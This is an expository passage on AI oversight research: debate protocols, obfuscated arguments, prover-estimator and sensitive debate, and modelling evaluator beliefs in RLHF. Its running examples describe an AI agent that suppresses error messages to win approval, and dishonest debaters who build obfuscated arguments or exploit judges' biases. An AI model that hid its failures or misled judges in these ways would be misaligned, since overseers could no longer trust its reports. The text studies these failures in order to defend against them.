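Irving and colleagues present the PSPACE result as an analogy. The result assumes perfect play, which training may not produce, and a judge who checks each step without error. Human judges make several kinds of error. For example, people tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias, so a defender that opens with a popular falsehood has an advantage.

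People may also fail to understand the dispute. A debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long might narrow to one inference full of words the judge has never seen. The judge can still check its form, just as anyone can see that "all blicks are daxes" and "this is a blick" imply "this is a dax". But Irving and colleagues ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. Another difficulty is that many human judgements weigh several lines of evidence together, whereas a debate explores only one. A debater can summarise the evidence and let its opponent challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues think this works when the overall judgement is a sum of separate considerations, but are unsure about other cases.

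They argue that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit debate in practice. For judges below that threshold, they suggest majority votes, training, or keeping debate to questions that people judge well. A majority vote would not help with an error that most judges share. Experiments with people and language models as judges have since given mixed results.

### Contradictions on different paths

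A debate follows only one of many possible paths, so a dishonest debater can take a different position on each path. Suppose the defender says that a program's library is installed, and the library has two versions. If the challenger objects that the new version is missing, the defender can say it meant the old one. If the challenger objects that the program does not run with the old version, the defender can say it meant the new one. Either reply answers the objection, and the judge cannot see that they are inconsistent because only one of them appears in the debate.

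*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the standard remedy, cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no access to the rest of the debate, and quote its answers to the judge. In the install debate, the challenger asks the copy which version it meant and then attacks that version. This is easy to arrange with language models, since the copy is the same model without the later messages. In theory, cross-examination also expands the questions a judge can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long.

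Irving and colleagues had already found in a toy experiment that commitment helps the honest side. Two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six pixels in total to an image classifier that acted as judge. The honest program won 74% of games when the liar could change its answer, and 89% when the liar had to name a digit in advance.

### Flaws that neither side can find

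In the prime-counting debate, the challenger has to know which half contains the error. Perfect debaters always know, but for real debaters, finding a false step can take far more computation than creating it. Barnes and Christiano found that this was a serious difficulty when they held debates between people about physics problems.

They illustrate the difficulty with RSA-2048, a very long number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest defender can claim that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none between X and its square root. The challenger knows that one of these statements is false, but cannot tell which without factoring the number. If the challenger guesses, the defender splits the chosen range again. After ten rounds of halving, the chance that the challenger has guessed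 right every time is 1 in 1,024.

In an obfuscated argument like this one, both sides may know the conclusion is false without being able to find the false step. Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct one. The debater picks a sub-claim that sounds relevant, would support its answer, and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. It then argues from that sub-claim and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, it has either arrived at a true claim or accumulated enough false ones to support almost anything.

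Honest arguments can be as long and complex as obfuscated ones, so a judge can't use those features to tell them apart. If a conclusion needs 100 steps and the judge is 99% sure of each one independently, the judge should be only about 37% sure of the conclusion. Even when an honest debater's argument is correct, a dishonest opponent can say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through the RSA example, because testing for primality is so much easier than factoring. For the physics problems, they found no reliable way to tell honest and obfuscated arguments apart.

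They concluded that one can trust an argument only if a random search would expose any flaw in it, either because the argument is small or because it would take many errors to overturn it. This is a serious limit for safety work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists a protocol without obfuscated arguments among the things researchers would need before they could use debate to argue that a system is safe.

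### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid the problem is to remove the search. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) does this with a protocol in which the defender writes out its entire reasoning in steps that a person could check. The challenger goes through the steps and names one that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays constant as the argument gets longer, and the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the argument's length, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

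A second version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, and the defender reviews the published studies. It leaves one out, predicting that 75% of human raters would see a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the challenger disputes this prediction, raters examine the study. The defender wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

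The number of ratings in this version grows with K² and not with the length of the argument. K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small shifts in human judgement. If every judgement shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most about K points. With the constants in the published protocol, the number of ratings comes to about 20 million even when K is 1. The theorem therefore describes how this number grows but gives little idea of how many ratings a real debate would need.

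The larger drawback is that the defender has to write everything out. A defender that has written a complex piece of software would need to document how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an AI's own reasoning can be short while the version that people could check is too long for the AI to produce. Debaters would then have to explore the long version selectively, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

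### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving announced a different solution in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. The defender, now called the prover, still splits its argument into parts, but the challenger, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the false part. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give the current version in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

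1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states how likely "yes" is.
2. The prover divides the question into a few sub-claims that together settle it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the sub-claims.
4. The prover picks one sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim as the question.
5. When the sub-claim is small enough, the judge decides whether it is true.

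At the end, the prover gains a reward equal to the size of the estimator's error if it named the error's direction correctly, and loses that amount if it did not. It also earns a reward at the start for agreeing with the estimator's first answer. In each round it can earn more by spotting that the estimator's new probabilities do not fit its old one.

Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It splits the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The estimator knows from the quick test that exactly one of these sub-claims is false. Neither player knows which, so the estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. For simplicity, suppose the judge can settle a whole range at once. If the prover picks a range at random and says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. On average it gains nothing,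 so the estimator avoids defeat by stating its uncertainty correctly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover has a positive expected payoff against any estimator, as long as the prover can answer its own sub-claims and its argument is "stable". They also prove that for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff close to what its share of correct answers earns, so the prover does not benefit from frequent false answers. This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. This term is 512 for three sub-claims and over a billion for ten. The proof also uses the true answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find it.

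Stability means that the conclusion does not depend on a few sub-claims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, because an error in any one step is enough to overturn the conclusion. An earlier version of the paper used a faulty definition of stability, which made the main theorem wrong. Three computer scientists, now among the paper's authors, found and fixed the error.

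The prover needs stability to win with a true argument, but the estimator does not need it to defeat a false one, so the protocol is more likely to reject correct answers than to accept wrong ones. In the install debate, an honest defender could achieve stability by running many overlapping tests of the software, so that the result does not depend on any single test. This is harder with a contract, which is sound only if every clause is. In the example from the last section, one definition on page 12 made the whole contract unsound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could verify the mathematical parts of an argument, leaving debate for the less exact parts. That might not help with contracts, which demand precision but depend on human interpretation.

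### Rejecting fragile arguments

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues presented a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The defender again divides its claim and states which sub-claims are true. If the challenger then shows that the argument is too fragile, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

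Suppose the defender says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when in fact most do not. At least a quarter of the papers the defender counts as supporting must then be misreported, so checking one of those papers at random finds an error with probability at least 1/4. If the defender had said that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one misreported paper could decide the outcome, and the challenger would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, the challenger can instead object that the argument is fragile. For more complicated arguments, the challenger calculates how often to pick each sub-claim so that it has a good chance of picking at least one error from any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion.

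The chance of finding an error shrinks with each level of the argument. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, one debate has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing a false claim, and about 190 debates would have a 95% chance. With 99 sub-claims at every level, checking everything would take nearly a million judgements.

This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it applies to each question, not just to the average over many. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the opponent does, whereas the estimator's best strategy can depend on the prover's. The challenger needs to understand how the argument fits together but does not need to know which sub-claims are false.

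Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can query but not look inside. For an argument with d levels, any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d judgements. This supports what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020. For the step-by-step arguments that the theory covers, debate can check a very large argument with few human judgements only if the argument is robust.

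### Why Google DeepMind chose debate

Shah and colleagues plan to focus mainly on debate, which they contrast mainly with methods that accept flawed feedback and rely on the model to generalise well from it. In weak-to-strong generalisation, for example, researchers change a model's architecture or training method in the hope that it will learn the intended behaviour from imperfect labels. Unlike error modelling, this doesn't require a description of the labels' mistakes. Shah and colleagues object that nobody has a good theory of which changes would produce the intended result. They cite a method that looks for a model's knowledge in its internal activity by requiring consistent answers to a statement and its negation. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that arbitrary features can also satisfy that requirement.

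Debate appeals to them because researchers can prove things about a protocol before superhuman systems exist and can test parts of it on current language models. They are more hopeful about improving feedback this way than about controlling generalisation well enough to rely on it.

Barnes and Christiano had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from obfuscated arguments. They believe that many important decisions rest on arguments too large and fragile for debate to verify. Overseers would then need either to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably expose flaws, or to trust what models learn from data. The newer proofs identify such a class, which strengthens the theoretical case for debate. But they also support Barnes and Christiano's concern, because the class excludes large arguments in which every step matters.

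### The last claim

All these protocols end with a claim small enough for a person to judge, and their guarantees assume that the person judges it correctly. Suppose most people wrongly believe that a program must run if its main files are present. The defender in the install debate could steer the argument to that point and win. The judge's confidence that the hidden failure was a success would rise from 0.8 towards 1, and its apparent value from 6 towards 10, so the debate would make the feedback worse.

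Allowing for disagreement among raters does not solve this. In the caffeine debate, the defender wins by predicting what raters will say, so if 75% of them see a flaw in a sound study, 75% is the winning prediction. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgements in practice are likely to be flawed, and leave open whether debate can work when people are wrong about some questions. Stability gives only partial protection, because a dishonest defender can divide its argument so that people misjudge many of the final claims. Irving has warned that systematic human bias could defeat the scheme however well the debaters are trained, though he thinks some protocols may withstand certain kinds of systematic error.

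## Modelling what the evaluator believes

Error modelling does not require the person judging a debate or critique to be correct. If an evaluator approves of a failed installation because the failure was hidden, their approval still shows that they like working installations, since they thought they saw one. Given an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs, an algorithm can learn this preference without repeating the mistake.

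Error modelling is most attractive where helping the evaluator is hardest. Some flaws have no short explanation, and some false claims persuade most people however the debate goes. Error modelling doesn't require explaining the flaw or changing anyone's mind. People show what they care about by reacting to situations as they understand them, and the AI, which may understand far more, establishes what really happened. For example, a client who could never check a contract of several thousand pages can still say that they don't want to pay twice for the same thing.

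The algorithm uses the evaluator's beliefs, b, to infer r from the feedback, then combines r with the real features, f, to score the agent. It therefore needs to know both b and f. We assume for now that it does, although finding out what people believe is hard and a wrong belief model can itself cause harm.

### From biases to beliefs

Researchers were correcting for known human errors before RLHF became common. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studies choices that do not match the chooser's values, such as those of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats lapses as random noise may predict this person's behaviour well and still wrongly infer that they value smoking.

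One bias they modelled is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so a person takes $100 today. If the same person is offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, they choose the $110, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

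In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in. If she had wanted donuts all along, she would have gone to another branch nearer her starting point, so without the bias her route looks like a mistake. To see how the bias explains it, suppose the nearer branch is 4 steps away, the café is 7 steps away, and the branch she passes is 2 steps before the café. Donuts are worth 6 to Alice, the café is worth 10, and k is 1. At the start, the nearest donuts feel worth 6/5, or 1.2, and the café 10/8, or 1.25, so she heads for the café. At the door of the branch she passes, donuts feel worth the full 6 and the café only 10/3, or about 3.3, so she goes in.

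Anyone who knows about the bias can infer Alice's values from her behaviour. Her first steps show that the café is worth more than 1.6 times as much to her as donuts, and her stop shows that it is worth less than 3 times as much. A perfectly patient person who walked to the café would have revealed less, only that they preferred it. Chan and colleagues demonstrated in 2021 that irrationality can help in this way if one models it correctly, as Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) note in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*.

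In another example, an agent eats donuts on two occasions out of three. Evans and colleagues' model still gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. This is only slightly above even odds, though it rises if one assumes that people seldom choose at random. A model without the bias infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The researchers also asked 120 people to explain walks like Alice's, and the explanations they rated highest involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This is limited support, because the participants had already seen the agent choose the café twice, and the agent was fictional, so there were no real preferences to check the answers against.

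The model also allows for false beliefs. Another walker takes a long route to the café, perhaps to avoid the donut shop. But if a noodle shop in the area has closed, the walker may have wanted noodles and not known it was shut. The same route could indicate either preference, so we need to know what the walker believed to tell which is right. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores how to learn people's biases, though it grants that if we knew them all in advance, using that knowledge would certainly be the best choice.

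Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave this kind of inference a common form. People reveal what they want by demonstrating a task, comparing two attempts, pushing a robot away or switching it off. Each of these can count as a choice among options, which the person makes more or less rationally in light of their values. To interpret the choice, an algorithm needs a "grounding function" that translates each option into behaviour. Lang and colleagues use the evaluator's beliefs as this function. When an evaluator prefers one log to another, the algorithm translates each log into whatever the evaluator thinks happened. In terms of features, the choice formula becomes:

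P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β · [b(o)·r − b(o′)·r])

Evaluators also have beliefs about what the AI will do next. Dandekar and colleagues describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer, safer one. An evaluator may prefer a clip of the cliff road because they assume the car will always drive this well. A car trained on that preference may drive off the edge if it is less skilled than the one in the clip. In a human study, the researchers significantly changed people's preferences by priming them with different beliefs about an agent's abilities. A belief model that covers only what happens in a clip can therefore leave out part of what the evaluator was judging. The researchers favour bringing people's expectations closer to what the agent can do, which changes the evaluator's beliefs instead of modelling them.

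### Solving for the evaluator's values

In the install example, the algorithm starts out knowing neither r₁, the value of a working install, nor r₂, the value of a failed one. The evaluator's scores for the two kinds of log, and the beliefs behind those scores, give it two equations:

- Visible error: 0 × r₁ + 1 × r₂ = −10
- Clean log: 0.8 × r₁ + 0.2 × r₂ = 6

The visible error gives r₂ = −10. Substituting that into the other equation gives 0.8 × r₁ = 8, so r₁ = 10. The algorithm has recovered the evaluator's values, (10, −10), and scores a hidden failure at −10, whereas RLHF scored it at 6. The evaluator's beliefs haven't changed, so they would still approve of the next hidden failure.

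If the evaluator only compares logs, the algorithm learns only the differences between scores, so it also needs one known score. The honest report that the agent left the computer alone provides one, because the evaluator believes neither feature is present and values the report at 0. Without that report, comparing the two logs would show only that r₁ − r₂ = 20. The algorithm could infer that success is much better than failure, but not whether a risky install is better than no attempt. Lang and Forré avoid this problem in their main results by assuming the evaluator can score each observation directly.

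The evaluator doesn't have to be certain about any install. Suppose the only evidence is a faulty status light, which shows green after 80% of working installs and 20% of failed ones, and red otherwise. If the evaluator knows this and expects half of all installs to work, a green light gives them the belief (0.8, 0.2) and a red light (0.2, 0.8). They score green at 6 and red at −6. The light is wrong about one install in five, but the two scores again give exactly (10, −10). Lang and colleagues prove that this sort of noise leaves no ambiguity if the evaluator reasons correctly about it and rules nothing out in advance, and the observations still carry enough information to undo it. A light that showed green half the time regardless of the outcome would not meet the last condition.

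Real feedback is too noisy to solve by hand, so they describe a training procedure that does the same thing.

1. The evaluator compares two observations.
2. The algorithm uses b and its current guess at r to predict the choice.
3. It adjusts r until its predictions match the evaluator's choices as closely as possible.
4. It scores the agent's behaviour by f(x)·r and trains the agent on that score.

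Ordinary RLHF fits a model to choices in much the same way, but uses the same estimate of value to predict the choices and to train the agent. The new procedure predicts choices from what the evaluator believes happened and trains the agent on what actually happened. With unlimited data, it finds values that would produce exactly the evaluator's choices. It requires the right β and a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs.

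If the features are right, this can take very little feedback. Lang and Forré give the example of writing stories for a child who cares about four things: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The child scores four stories with different mixtures of these features at −3, 1, 0 and 4. Solving the four equations gives values of −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The algorithm can then predict how much the child would like any other story whose features it can identify. Real children are less consistent, but the example shows why it helps to learn a few values instead of a separate score for every story.

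Error modelling helps only if the features are easier to identify than value itself. A model with a single feature called "goodness", where f is the true value of each behaviour and b is its apparent value, would be correct but useless, because anyone who could write down f would already know how good each behaviour is. It is easier to establish whether a program runs than how good it is for the program to run, but it is less clear which features of a legal contract or a research plan would be easier to identify than its value.

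### What the feedback cannot reveal

Now suppose that the agent suppresses every error message, so the evaluator never sees a visible failure. Only one equation is left:

0.8 × r₁ + 0.2 × r₂ = 6

The true values, (10, −10), satisfy it, but (7, 2) also does, since 5.6 + 0.4 = 6, and so does (5, 10), under which a failed install is better than a working one. More feedback on clean logs cannot show which pair is the true one, because an evaluator with any of these values would give the same feedback.

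The choice between them greatly affects what the AI does. With (7, 2), it would run the installer even on a computer where the install cannot work, since a failure would be worth 2 and leaving the computer alone would be worth 0. With (5, 10), it would try to make every install fail. Ordinary RLHF scores all clean logs at 6, which gives the AI no reason to prefer failure to success. So a correct belief model can lead to a worse result than no belief model, and Lang and colleagues give their own example of this.

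The ambiguity is the set of changes to r that leave b(o)·r the same for every observation the evaluator judges but alter f(x)·r for at least one behaviour. Here it consists of the multiples of (1, −4). Adding 1 to the value of success and subtracting 4 from the value of failure changes the score of a clean log by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Subtracting 3 times this change from the true values gives (7, 2), and subtracting 5 times it gives (5, 10).

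The ambiguity vanishes if every f(x) lies in the span of the b(o), which means that one can build each f(x) by adding and subtracting multiples of the evaluator's beliefs. With both kinds of log, one can build a working install like this:

(1, 0) = 1.25 × (0.8, 0.2) − 0.25 × (0, 1)

Combining the apparent values in the same way gives 1.25 × 6 − 0.25 × (−10) = 10, the true value of a working install. This works because value is a weighted sum of features, so any combination of beliefs that produces an outcome's features also produces its value. Clean logs alone yield only multiples of (0.8, 0.2), none of which is a pure success or a pure failure.

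Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. They prove that the span condition guarantees completeness, and is also necessary if r could be anything. If we know something about r in advance, fewer observations may be enough. For example, suppose we know that the evaluator dislikes a failed install exactly as much as they like a working one. Then r₂ = −r₁, the equation for the clean log becomes 0.6 × r₁ = 6, and clean logs alone give the right answer.

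The same idea applies to a simplified robot hand that moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The evaluator sees the grid from one side, so some positions look alike. If the algorithm considers every way of valuing a press, it may conclude that pressing beside the button is good in one position and bad in its mirror image. The evaluator can't tell these positions apart, so the errors cancel in the feedback. If the algorithm assumes that people don't care which way round the scene is, mirror images must have the same value, and the ambiguity disappears.

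### Whole histories instead of features

Lang and colleagues had already proved a similar result for beliefs about complete histories, meaning everything the agent did from start to finish. They put these beliefs in a matrix B, with a row for each possible log and a column for each possible history. Each entry is the probability the evaluator assigns to that history after seeing that log. Multiplying B by a list of the histories' true values gives the apparent value of each log.

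The kernel of B is the set of changes to the list of history values that leave every apparent value the same. When each history always leaves the same log but some histories share one, B has more columns than rows, so its kernel must contain nonzero changes. However, the value of a history in their model is the sum of the values of the states it passes through, which rules out many changes. If Γ is the matrix that adds up these state values, the ambiguity is ker B ∩ im Γ, the set of changes that could arise from different state values but don't affect the apparent values, given the evaluator's beliefs. The feedback determines the value of every history, up to a constant, exactly when this set contains only zero.

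Their NumPy example shows how the sums can remove an ambiguity. The evaluator can't tell a quiet NumPy install from stopping after Python, but they can recognise all the other histories, and the algorithm can use those to infer the missing information.

- Doing nothing is worth 0, and a visible attempt to install NumPy without Python fails and is worth −1. A visible failure therefore costs 1.
- Installing Python and then visibly failing to install NumPy is worth 0. Without the failure it would be worth 1, so that is the value of stopping after Python.
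- Suppose the evaluator is 90% confident that a silent log means NumPy is installed, and scores it at 5.5. Stopping accounts for 0.1 × 1 of this score, which leaves 5.4. A quiet install is therefore worth 5.4 / 0.9, or 6.

In the CUDA example, the algorithm has no such workaround. A successful install produces the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only an average of the two successes' values. Both are actually worth 11, but if the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, values of 2 with normal logging and 20 with errors suppressed fit the feedback just as well. An agent trained on those values would suppress errors, even though the algorithm had an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs.

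Even this small example needs a matrix with five rows and eight columns. A real computer has far too many possible histories to list, and people don't assign probabilities to complete histories. Lang and Forré therefore replaced histories with features.

### Recognising every kind of problem

In practice, completeness requires the evaluator to recognise every kind of problem some of the time, unless prior knowledge about their values fills the gap. Lang and Forré give the example of an evaluator who scores blocks of computer code, where the relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator misses a vulnerability in one block and notices none in the others, so their scores contain no information about how they value vulnerabilities, and an algorithm could infer that the evaluator likes them. Adding a block with a vulnerability that the evaluator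 notices removes the ambiguity. The evaluator still misreads the original block, but the algorithm can now infer that they dislike vulnerabilities and lower that block's score too.

This approach requires much less of evaluators than amplified oversight does. They can miss most vulnerabilities, as long as the algorithm can find them and can identify which ones the evaluator missed. If the evaluator marks down a safe block because they wrongly believe it has a vulnerability, the low score is still evidence of how they feel about vulnerabilities.

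Lang and Forré suggest that the observations could also be simulations, designed to find out what the evaluator thinks of particular situations, rather than records of the agent's real work. A developer whose agent hides its errors could mock up a log with a visible failure and ask people to score it, much as McAleese and colleagues inserted bugs into code to train their critic. This works only for problems that the developer can think of and the evaluator can understand. If an AI finds a new way to cause harm that nobody recognises even when they see it, the evaluators' feedback will contain no sign that they object to it.

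Occasional recognition is necessary in general, but it isn't always enough. An evaluator who sees only clean logs always assigns failure a probability of 0.2, so the algorithm can't separate the value they place on success from the value they place on failure. To do that, it needs observations that lead the evaluator to assign different probabilities to the two outcomes. For example, if people always assume that a polished report is accurate, the algorithm may never learn from their scores how much they care about accuracy alone.

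### Testing the method on a simulated evaluator

Lang and colleagues tested belief modelling on their CUDA and NumPy examples. They simulated the evaluator, so they could give the algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs. They also trained it on the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of histories, which removed any error from limited data. They then fitted a value for each state and calculated the best policy for those values. The experiment therefore tests whether the method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether they would hold with real people.

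They compared ordinary RLHF with the belief-aware version in four cases, with the penalties for hiding errors and for verbose logging both set to 1. The table gives all eight results. Its last column follows from the rewards in the examples.

| Case | Algorithm | What the agent does | Average overestimation | Average underestimation | Failure | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works 50% of the time; evaluator reads a silent log as a hidden failure with probability 0.5 | RLHF | Installs, hiding errors | 1.5 | 0 | Deceptive inflation | 3 |
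| Same | Belief-aware | Installs, hiding errors | 1.5 | 0 | Deceptive inflation | 3 |
| CUDA works 10% of the time; evaluator reads a silent log as a hidden failure with probability 0.9 | RLHF | Installs with full logging | 0 | 0 | Overjustification | −2.5 |
| Same | Belief-aware | Skips CUDA | 0 | 5.4 | None | 1 |
| NumPy works 50% of the time; evaluator reads a silent log as success with probability 0.9 | RLHF | Skips NumPy | 4.5 | 0 | Both | 1 |
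| Same | Belief-aware | Installs with default logging | 0 | 0.25 | None | 3 |
| NumPy works 50% of the time; evaluator reads a silent log as success with probability 0.1 | RLHF | Installs with verbose logging | 0 | 0 | Overjustification | 2.5 |
| Same | Belief-aware | Installs with default logging | 0 | 2.25 | None | 3 |

RLHF failed in all four cases, and the belief-aware version found the best policy in three of them. One of the three was the NumPy example with the trusting evaluator. To this evaluator, skipping NumPy appeared to be worth 5.5 and the quiet install 2.75, but they are really worth 1 and 3. The belief-aware version still learned from the evaluator's feedback to choose the quiet install, which the evaluator would have wanted if they had known the facts.

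The theory predicts both successes with NumPy, since that example has no ambiguity. The CUDA example is ambiguous, which explains why the belief-aware agent kept hiding errors when the install worked half the time. The ambiguity also means that the feedback did not guarantee the right answer when the install worked 10% of the time. Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The fitting procedure happened to settle on values that led to the right choice, when other values would have matched the feedback equally well. All ten training runs produced the same policy, so the result did not vary by chance between runs.

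They suggest looking for algorithms that choose safe values from those that fit the feedback, or that act cautiously when the feedback leaves several possibilities open. If the evaluator has seen only clean logs, their feedback is compatible with almost any value for a failed install, so a cautious agent would leave a computer alone when it expected the install to fail. But an agent that guarded against every possibility would never install anything, because the feedback is also compatible with (−10, 70), which makes a working install as bad as a failed one really is.

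## Can errors be told apart from values?

So far, the algorithm has been given the evaluator's exact beliefs. In practice, a developer must estimate them, and the obvious evidence is the same feedback used to infer the evaluator's values. The main objection to error modelling is that developers cannot use this feedback to tell beliefs and values apart.

In the install example, we attributed the evaluator's scores of −10 for a visible error and 6 for a clean log to the values (10, −10) and the belief (0.8, 0.2) about clean logs. But suppose the evaluator instead values a working install at −10 and a failed one at 10. An error message convinces them that the install worked, and a clean log gives them the belief (0.2, 0.8). They score the visible error at 1 × (−10) = −10 and the clean log at 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 10 = 6. This evaluator wants the install to fail, yet gives the same feedback as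 the first. Most people would dismiss the second explanation at once, but they couldn't rule it out from the scores alone.

### Any behaviour fits any values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is completely general. The setting is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm watches what a person does and infers what the person is trying to achieve. The paper describes the person with two objects, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants to take it. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy. It includes everything that affects how the person's wants become actions, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and bias. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

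The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

A person's behaviour therefore rules out no values at all, unless one knows something about the planner. Three strange explanations always fit:

- The person wants nothing, and would act the same way whatever they wanted.
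- The person wants to do exactly what they do. Every action they take has a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and they always choose the highest reward.
- The person wants to do anything except what they do. Every action they take has a reward of −1, every other action has a reward of 0, and they always choose the lowest reward.

More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the algorithm knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. When the evaluator's beliefs were known, by contrast, a log with a visible failure could remove an ambiguity about their values. The theorem also covers feedback, because comparing two clips or answering a question about one's values is behaviour too.

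The possible damage is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues about AI systems that receive a corrupted reward signal. It implies that, whatever policy an AI follows, the person might have a reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the three strange explanations are among the simplest.

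Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that explain a policy can calculate the policy by running the planner on the reward function. The program for an explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the strange explanations needs only that shortest program and a few extra lines, such as "return this policy whatever the reward", so no other explanation can be much shorter.

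If (p, R) is a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour, one can also reverse the values in it by replacing R with −R and adding a line to the planner that flips the sign back. The new explanation fits equally well and is about as long, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their exact opposite, such as the values of the evaluator who wants installs to fail.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the sensible explanation is longer than the strange ones. They discuss an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to specify the size of such an effect for each person and product, which takes many more lines than "return this policy".

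These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Inventing such a language does little to get around the results, because its designer would already need to know the sensible explanation.

### Better predictions are not enough

Christiano had made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

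Machine learning usually selects the model that makes the most accurate predictions. But a perfect model of a person also predicts their mistakes, so an AI that copied it would do no better than the person. To do better, the AI needs an error model, which specifies which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving, where people are roughly rational. They are less likely to work for designing a city or running a company.

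Lang and Forré's method faces a milder form of this problem, because it doesn't try to explain everything a person does. It assumes that the evaluator's scores follow b(o)·r, so all the systematic errors are in b. Developers can also gather evidence about b separately, by asking evaluators what they think happened. The evaluator who reads logs backwards would say that an error message means the install worked. This answer is itself behaviour, and the evaluator could be lying, but assuming that people usually report their beliefs honestly is much safer than assuming that they usually act rationally. Asking is less useful when evaluators can't say what they believe, for example when an answer just seems good to them.

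### Replies that add assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and they often agree in these judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions not learned from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them would let an algorithm infer the rest from data.

Every method of inferring values relies on some assumption of this kind. The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that people are more likely to choose better options, which rules out the person who always does the opposite of what they want. However, under this model every consistent mistake counts as a preference. Evans and colleagues add a specific bias, such as impatience. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues assume that people plan for a while, act, and then plan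 again. Because this allows for short-sighted plans that fail, their algorithm can infer a goal even from actions that don't achieve it.

An assumption about a specific bias can also be wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An algorithm that attributes this behaviour to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

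### Learning the biases from data

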